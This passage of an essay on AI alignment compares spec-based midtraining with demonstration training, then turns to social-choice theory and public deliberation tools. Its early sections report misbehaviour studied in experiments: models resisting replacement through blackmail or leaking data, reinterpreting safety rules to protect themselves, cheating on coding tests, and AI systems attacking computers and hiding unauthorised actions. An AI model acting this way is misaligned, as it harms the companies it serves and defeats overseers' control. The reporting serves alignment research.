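Li and colleagues also tried the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's. In these, an AI working with a company's email learned that it might be replaced and that it could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The demonstrations were short conversations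 with no tools and no hidden temptation, so the tests put the model in a new setting.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misbehaviour | Qwen3-32B: misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning about the spec | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Anthropic had similar success with documents about Claude's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on a large collection of invented articles, podcasts and stories cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The models that could recall the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, so they had apparently done more than memorise it.

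However, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to value without consistently speaking as if those values were its own.

### Rules, and the reasons for rules

The middle row of the table is based on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's 2024 method of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. In midtraining, by contrast, the model learns about the rules and their purpose in advance, much as it learns facts about the world.

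The comparison isn't quite fair to deliberative alignment, because Li and colleagues copied only its first stage, in which the model imitates example conversations, and left out the reinforcement learning that follows. With many more examples, the imitation stage also brought Qwen3's misbehaviour close to zero. Midtraining may therefore mostly reduce the amount of data needed, since it achieved the same result on that model with about a tenth as many examples.

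Midtraining may have another advantage, because it worked without any training on private reasoning. Models trained on the documents and then only on finished replies still misbehaved less than models trained on the reasoning but not on the documents. A developer who worries that training on the chain of thought would make it less reliable as evidence, as Google's accidental penalty seems to have done, could use midtraining instead.

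Li and colleagues then compared reasons with more detailed rules. They used three versions of their spec, all containing the same five rules. The first contained only those rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many narrower ones. The second and third were equally long, and the amount of training was the same for all three.

Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. For instance, an AI might argue that the company can't replace it because a rule forbids disrupting the company's work. On Qwen2.5, the misuse rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

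This is probably the best evidence that explanations themselves help, since the amount of text can't account for the difference. But it comes from one set of rules about self-preservation, and detailed rules also worked. A developer who can list most situations in advance may not need to explain much.

*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used the same two stages. It reports that fine-tuning on example chats gave the model traits that held up in new settings, which is a further reason to doubt that the documents alone explain the carry-over.

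### When stories about good AIs did not help

OpenAI had less success in March 2026. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 invented stories, news articles and textbook passages. In each one, an AI chose to behave well, and the text explained why it had avoided the alternative. A second copy of the model trained on the same number of documents in which AIs behaved badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then practised reasoning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks.

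On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. In realistic conversations, the gap between the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly disappeared, and both did as well as or better than the copy trained without the documents. On agentic tasks, such as programming problems that could be passed only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

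On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may simply have made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model. If so, some of the benefit that other studies attribute to good reasons might come just from mentioning the problem.

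The exception was a blackmail test, where the copy that had read about good AIs did better, as in Anthropic's experiments. Several differences could explain why OpenAI's other results were so much weaker. Its documents came from an existing public collection and didn't discuss a particular spec. OpenAI also left out safety training, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents worked best when demonstrations followed them.

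The two studies also used different tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, and found that the benefits of their documents lasted through this stage. OpenAI used mathematics and code, which is a harder test of whether the lessons last. Developers now do a lot of that kind of training, so OpenAI's result may be more relevant to a company building a reasoning model.

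Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why stories helped. Their stories narrated the AI's thoughts and feelings as it made decisions, but the researchers accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

### More judgment in the Model Spec

Despite these mixed results, OpenAI has moved towards teaching judgment. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. Its revised Model Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

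OpenAI is exploring training methods that would teach models why these principles matter. Its models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), so their behaviour can't show how well the new approach works.

The change may also be smaller than it looks. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. He argues that the five values are still rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character. He also complains that many of the new examples are too easy. If safety, honesty and the patient's wishes all favour the same reply, the example doesn't show which should prevail when they conflict, and a model could draw the wrong lesson from it, as it could from the cheese example.

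*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve leading models scenarios that forced a choice between two principles. The models' responses often differed, and the researchers traced this partly to contradictions and ambiguities in the model specs. Explaining the purpose of each principle separately doesn't settle such cases, because the model also needs guidance on how much each one matters.

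In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

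By then, Anthropic had been teaching its models reasons for more than a year, starting while Opus 4.5 was in training. Lindsey doesn't compare these models with ones that learned only from demonstrations, so teaching reasons may still be the better method. But it hasn't solved the problem, and a fall from 22% to 1% on three tests doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave elsewhere.

It is also becoming harder to check whether a model uses the reasons it was taught. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore working on methods that examine what happens inside the network.

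### The author of the reasons

In these experiments, the reasons came from documents and instructions that researchers wrote or chose, not from users explaining what they wanted. *SpecAlign* (2026), which presents another method for training models on such documents, explicitly makes the provider's spec the main target of alignment. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which users direct the model's work.

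A developer has good reason to set some of these boundaries alone. Someone who wants help with blackmail isn't entitled to have the model learn their reasons, and ordinary users may never have thought about how an AI should react to being replaced.

In passages of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI does ask its models to consider how a user might respond to overlooked information or a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email that they might regret, the model can point this out. But it should not treat its prediction of the person's decision as a decision they have already made. This is close to a standard based on what users would endorse, with the important addition that users do the reflecting themselves.

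Even so, approving of a model's replies does not mean approving of the reasons behind them. Suppose thousands of patients give high ratings to advice against suddenly stopping a drug. One developer's document gives the danger of withdrawal as the reason for this advice, while another's gives the principle that patients should always defer to their doctors. The two developers' models give the same replies, and the patients rate them equally.

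Then a doctor mistakenly gives a patient a schedule that reduces the dose dangerously fast. The first model warns the patient and suggests checking with a pharmacist, while the second tells the patient to follow the doctor's instructions. Many of the patients who liked the original advice would reject the principle of deferring to doctors if someone explained it, but the developer could not have learned that from their ratings.

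## Groups that agree on outcomes but not on reasons, and the reverse

Patients can give the same advice the same rating for different reasons, and developers have to turn the judgments of many such people into one system. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats RLHF as one way of doing this. RLHF combines people's judgments of outputs, but developers could instead combine people's reasons and work out the verdict from those. The two methods can give opposite results even when nobody has reasoned badly.

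### Three raters and one reply

Suppose three raters agree that a reply to a patient is acceptable only if it is both accurate and kind. They judge one reply as follows.

| | Accurate? | Kind? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a developer trains a system on the majority's verdicts, the system learns to avoid replies like this one. It would learn to write them if the developer instead took the majority view on accuracy and on kindness, then applied the rule that all three raters accept.

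In 1986, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this pattern in courts where several judges decide together. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions back to 1922. The pattern is now usually called the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons about connected questions.

Combining reasons can even produce a result that everyone opposes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the guard. But each condition is accepted by two of the three, so a decision based on majority votes on the conditions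 would be to buy it.

Using probabilities instead of majorities doesn't remove the problem. Multiplying the shares of raters who approve of the reply's accuracy and kindness gives 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44. The score would be the same if two raters had said yes to both questions and the third no to both, but then a majority would have accepted the reply. To tell these groups apart, the developer has to keep each rater's answers together.

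### Why no voting rule avoids the dilemma

List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They ask for a procedure that meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: it works for every combination of judgments that rational people could hold.
- Anonymity: it gives the same result whoever holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

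They also want the group's judgments to be complete (it accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). They prove that no procedure can guarantee all of this, even for two people judging two connected claims.

Among the three raters, "accurate", "kind" and "not acceptable" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat equally supported statements alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it calls the reply accurate and kind but not acceptable. If it rejects them, it calls the reply acceptable but neither accurate nor kind. Either result breaks the rule that a reply is acceptable if and only if it is accurate and kind.

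A group therefore has to give something up, for example by letting one person decide or by accepting only statements with very broad support. For three questions, requiring support from more than two thirds of the raters guarantees consistency, but with three raters that means unanimity, and this group would reach no judgment. Discussion might also bring people's views into a pattern where the raters can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is to one side of everyone who says no. If the number of raters is odd, the majority's answers will then match those of the person in the middle. Raters 1, 2 and 3 can't be lined up this way.

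The remaining option is to give some questions priority, usually those about reasons. List and Pettit think this works well when people agree on which questions come first, but people often disagree about that. For example, a rater who is sure that a reply is unacceptable may conclude from this that it can't have been kind.

When the questions have right answers, whether to combine reasons or verdicts depends on which mistake matters more. Suppose each rater independently has a 70% chance of being right on each question, whatever their other answers. If a reply is both accurate and kind, combining the reasons accepts it 61% of the time and combining the verdicts only 49%. If it is accurate but unkind, combining the reasons correctly rejects it 83% of the time and combining the verdicts 89%. A developer most worried about accepting bad medical replies has some reason to prefer verdicts.

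### Agreement without a shared theory

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it while leaving fundamental principles open. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thinks such agreements help keep society stable and let people with different beliefs show one another respect.

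One rater may think medical advice should minimise suffering, while another believes people have a religious duty to look after their bodies. Both can approve of telling the patient to follow the doctor's safe schedule. If the developer made them agree on a moral theory first, they might never get to rate the advice.

This supports collecting verdicts, but not verdicts alone, because Sunstein's lawyers also agree on a narrow explanation, such as "the schedule avoids the danger of withdrawal". A short rationale can record that explanation without asking anyone for a theory of ethics.

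People can also agree on a principle but not on what it requires. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" makes it possible to write constitutions. John Rawls had a related idea, the "overlapping consensus", in which Catholics and secular humanists, for example, might support the same basic principles of justice for different reasons (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004).

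A principle for AI can win support in the same way. Nearly everyone would vote for "respect the patient's choices". Some would take it to mean that the chatbot should help a reluctant patient renew the prescription, and others that it should first make sure the patient understands the risk. If the developer trains a model on the phrase alone, people will still disagree about what it means, and the model's interpretation will determine what the chatbot does.

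### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Narrow agreements give little guidance in new cases, where the same raters may disagree, but broader principles can give more. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offers a way to judge such principles. It holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. To apply the test, we compare individuals' possible objections to a principle with their objections to the alternatives.

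Scanlon denies that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a serious burden on one. In his best-known example, a technician is trapped in a television transmitter room and suffers painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching. A million users might slightly prefer breezy medical replies, while one patient takes such a reply as permission to stop a drug suddenly when doing so is dangerous. A system that adds up ratings could favor the breezy style if enough users preferred it, but Scanlon's test would probably rule it out because of the harm to that patient.

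People who disagree can also debate each other's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes one group that defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another that would limit harmful speech to protect human dignity. Preference data show only that the groups rank the two policies in opposite orders, as if they simply had different tastes.

The weak point in Scanlon's test is that people disagree about which objections are reasonable. A developer who decides for them may end up enforcing its own view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want those affected to negotiate standards for each AI role, also warn against confusing a rule for combining judgments with a standard of what is right. A developer could therefore accept Scanlon's standard and still count votes, if voting were the most reliable way to find principles that meet it.

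### Asking the public for principles

In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 people to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them through Polis, an online platform for large discussions. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the researchers reduced the proposals to 75 principles, which had about a 50% overlap with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias.

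The results included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should not give advice". In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that two people can vote for such a sentence and mean quite different things by it. They tried to collect something more specific from a sample of 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation.

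Each participant chose a question put to a chatbot by one of three users: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking which weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how the chatbot should respond. If the participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. For the abortion question, one person's card might be about letting the girl make her own choice, and another's about helping her find people with more life experience.

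Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. For instance, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints. The "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

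The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, both judgments count towards D. In the abortion case, women with relevant experience mentioned "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns a single value.

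Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly, even when others had judged a different value wiser. The graph contained only one small cycle, which the researchers left out.

Part of this agreement may come from the definition of a value. Someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" may sincerely accept a card about finding wise mentors, even though it omits their belief that abortion kills a person. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people who began with more ideological statements felt just as well represented as the others, which is some evidence against this worry. But this finding doesn't show that they would accept what a chatbot trained on the graph would tell the girl.

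### A mediator that writes the group's statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used reasons differently in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

About five people each wrote a private paragraph, usually with a justification, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings as in an election. The participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions.

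In 75 groups, a sixth person, who had some training and earned a bonus for winning statements, acted as mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also preferred revised statements to the originals about two thirds of the time. Revisions based on the criticisms did better than revisions written without them, so people weren't just rewarding their own extra effort.

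In terms of the discursive dilemma, these groups voted on a whole statement instead of on each reason, but the reasons helped produce better options. Such a system could use the complaints of Raters 2 and 3 to try to write a new reply that all three raters find accurate and kind, which neither way of counting their votes can do.

The process also changed people's views. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of the question rose from 22.8% before the process to 38.6% after it. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. Majorities grew more often than minorities did, but the machine's statements still reflected minority views. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

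The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The participants heard no expert testimony and the machine didn't check facts, so a group could converge on a mistake.

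### Later attempts

OpenAI helped pay for the moral graph through a programme that funded ten teams to design ways for the public to give input into AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They suggested that other kinds of participation might have to come from outside the technology industry.

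*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) builds principles from reasons that raters have already written. In one comparison, a user says, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both replies ask what this means. The rater prefers the longer reply because the shorter one asks the user to rephrase "in English", which the rater found snarky. A model given only the choice might instead infer a principle about detail.

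A language model turns such reasons into general principles, groups similar ones and keeps those that best predict people's choices. The researchers then add principles from people's general statements about how AI should behave, since raters seldom mention dangers that rarely come up in ordinary conversations. People strongly preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone. But only the preferred constitution drew on the general statements, so the comparison doesn't show how much the raters' reasons contributed.

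*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise the principles for publicly run models. Repeated testing would help with vague principles because people would see how a model applies them, but it would also take a lot of their time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and hands this work to AI representatives. That saves effort, but people whose representatives deliberate for them haven't yet reflected on the issue themselves.

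### Endorsement or persuasion?

We would expect high approval from a process that helped people work out what they believe, but a flattering interviewer or a skilful writer could also produce it.

The moral graph is especially open to this doubt because Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories that made each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test for this by showing other participants an equally good story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If most of those participants also called that change wise, the graph's arrows would mainly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

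The mediator has stronger evidence in its favour. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction groups moved. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure. However, people don't always notice what influences them, and a well-written statement can persuade without leaning to one side. The groups that didn't converge had read one another's raw opinions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fair mediation from that of polished prose.

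People may also approve of a statement without believing it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that "common ground" includes claims people accept for the sake of discussion, and they warn that seeking approval from very large groups could produce bland statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's deeper objection that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary language models' summaries underrepresent minority views, and it recommends judging the quality of deliberation instead of users' satisfaction.

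*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) looked for steering more directly. Some participants reflected with an AI before joining a group discussion, and 13.8% of them switched sides or moved to or from neutral, compared with 6.4% of a control group. By the end of the discussion, their overall change in opinion was no different from the other groups', which the researchers take as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. This is reasonable evidence against a strong push in one direction, but an AI that pushed different people in opposite directions could produce the same average.

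A better test would give participants time to reconsider and confront them with objections. Participants in the moral graph study typically finished in 15 minutes and gave their opinion of the process immediately. Researchers could return a month later with the best objections to each person's values card, and include a few altered cards to see whether people notice. They could also show participants what a chatbot trained on the graph says to the Christian girl. Someone who approved of "Informed Autonomy" on a card might withdraw that approval after reading the reply, or might decide that the value was right and the chatbot had misunderstood it.
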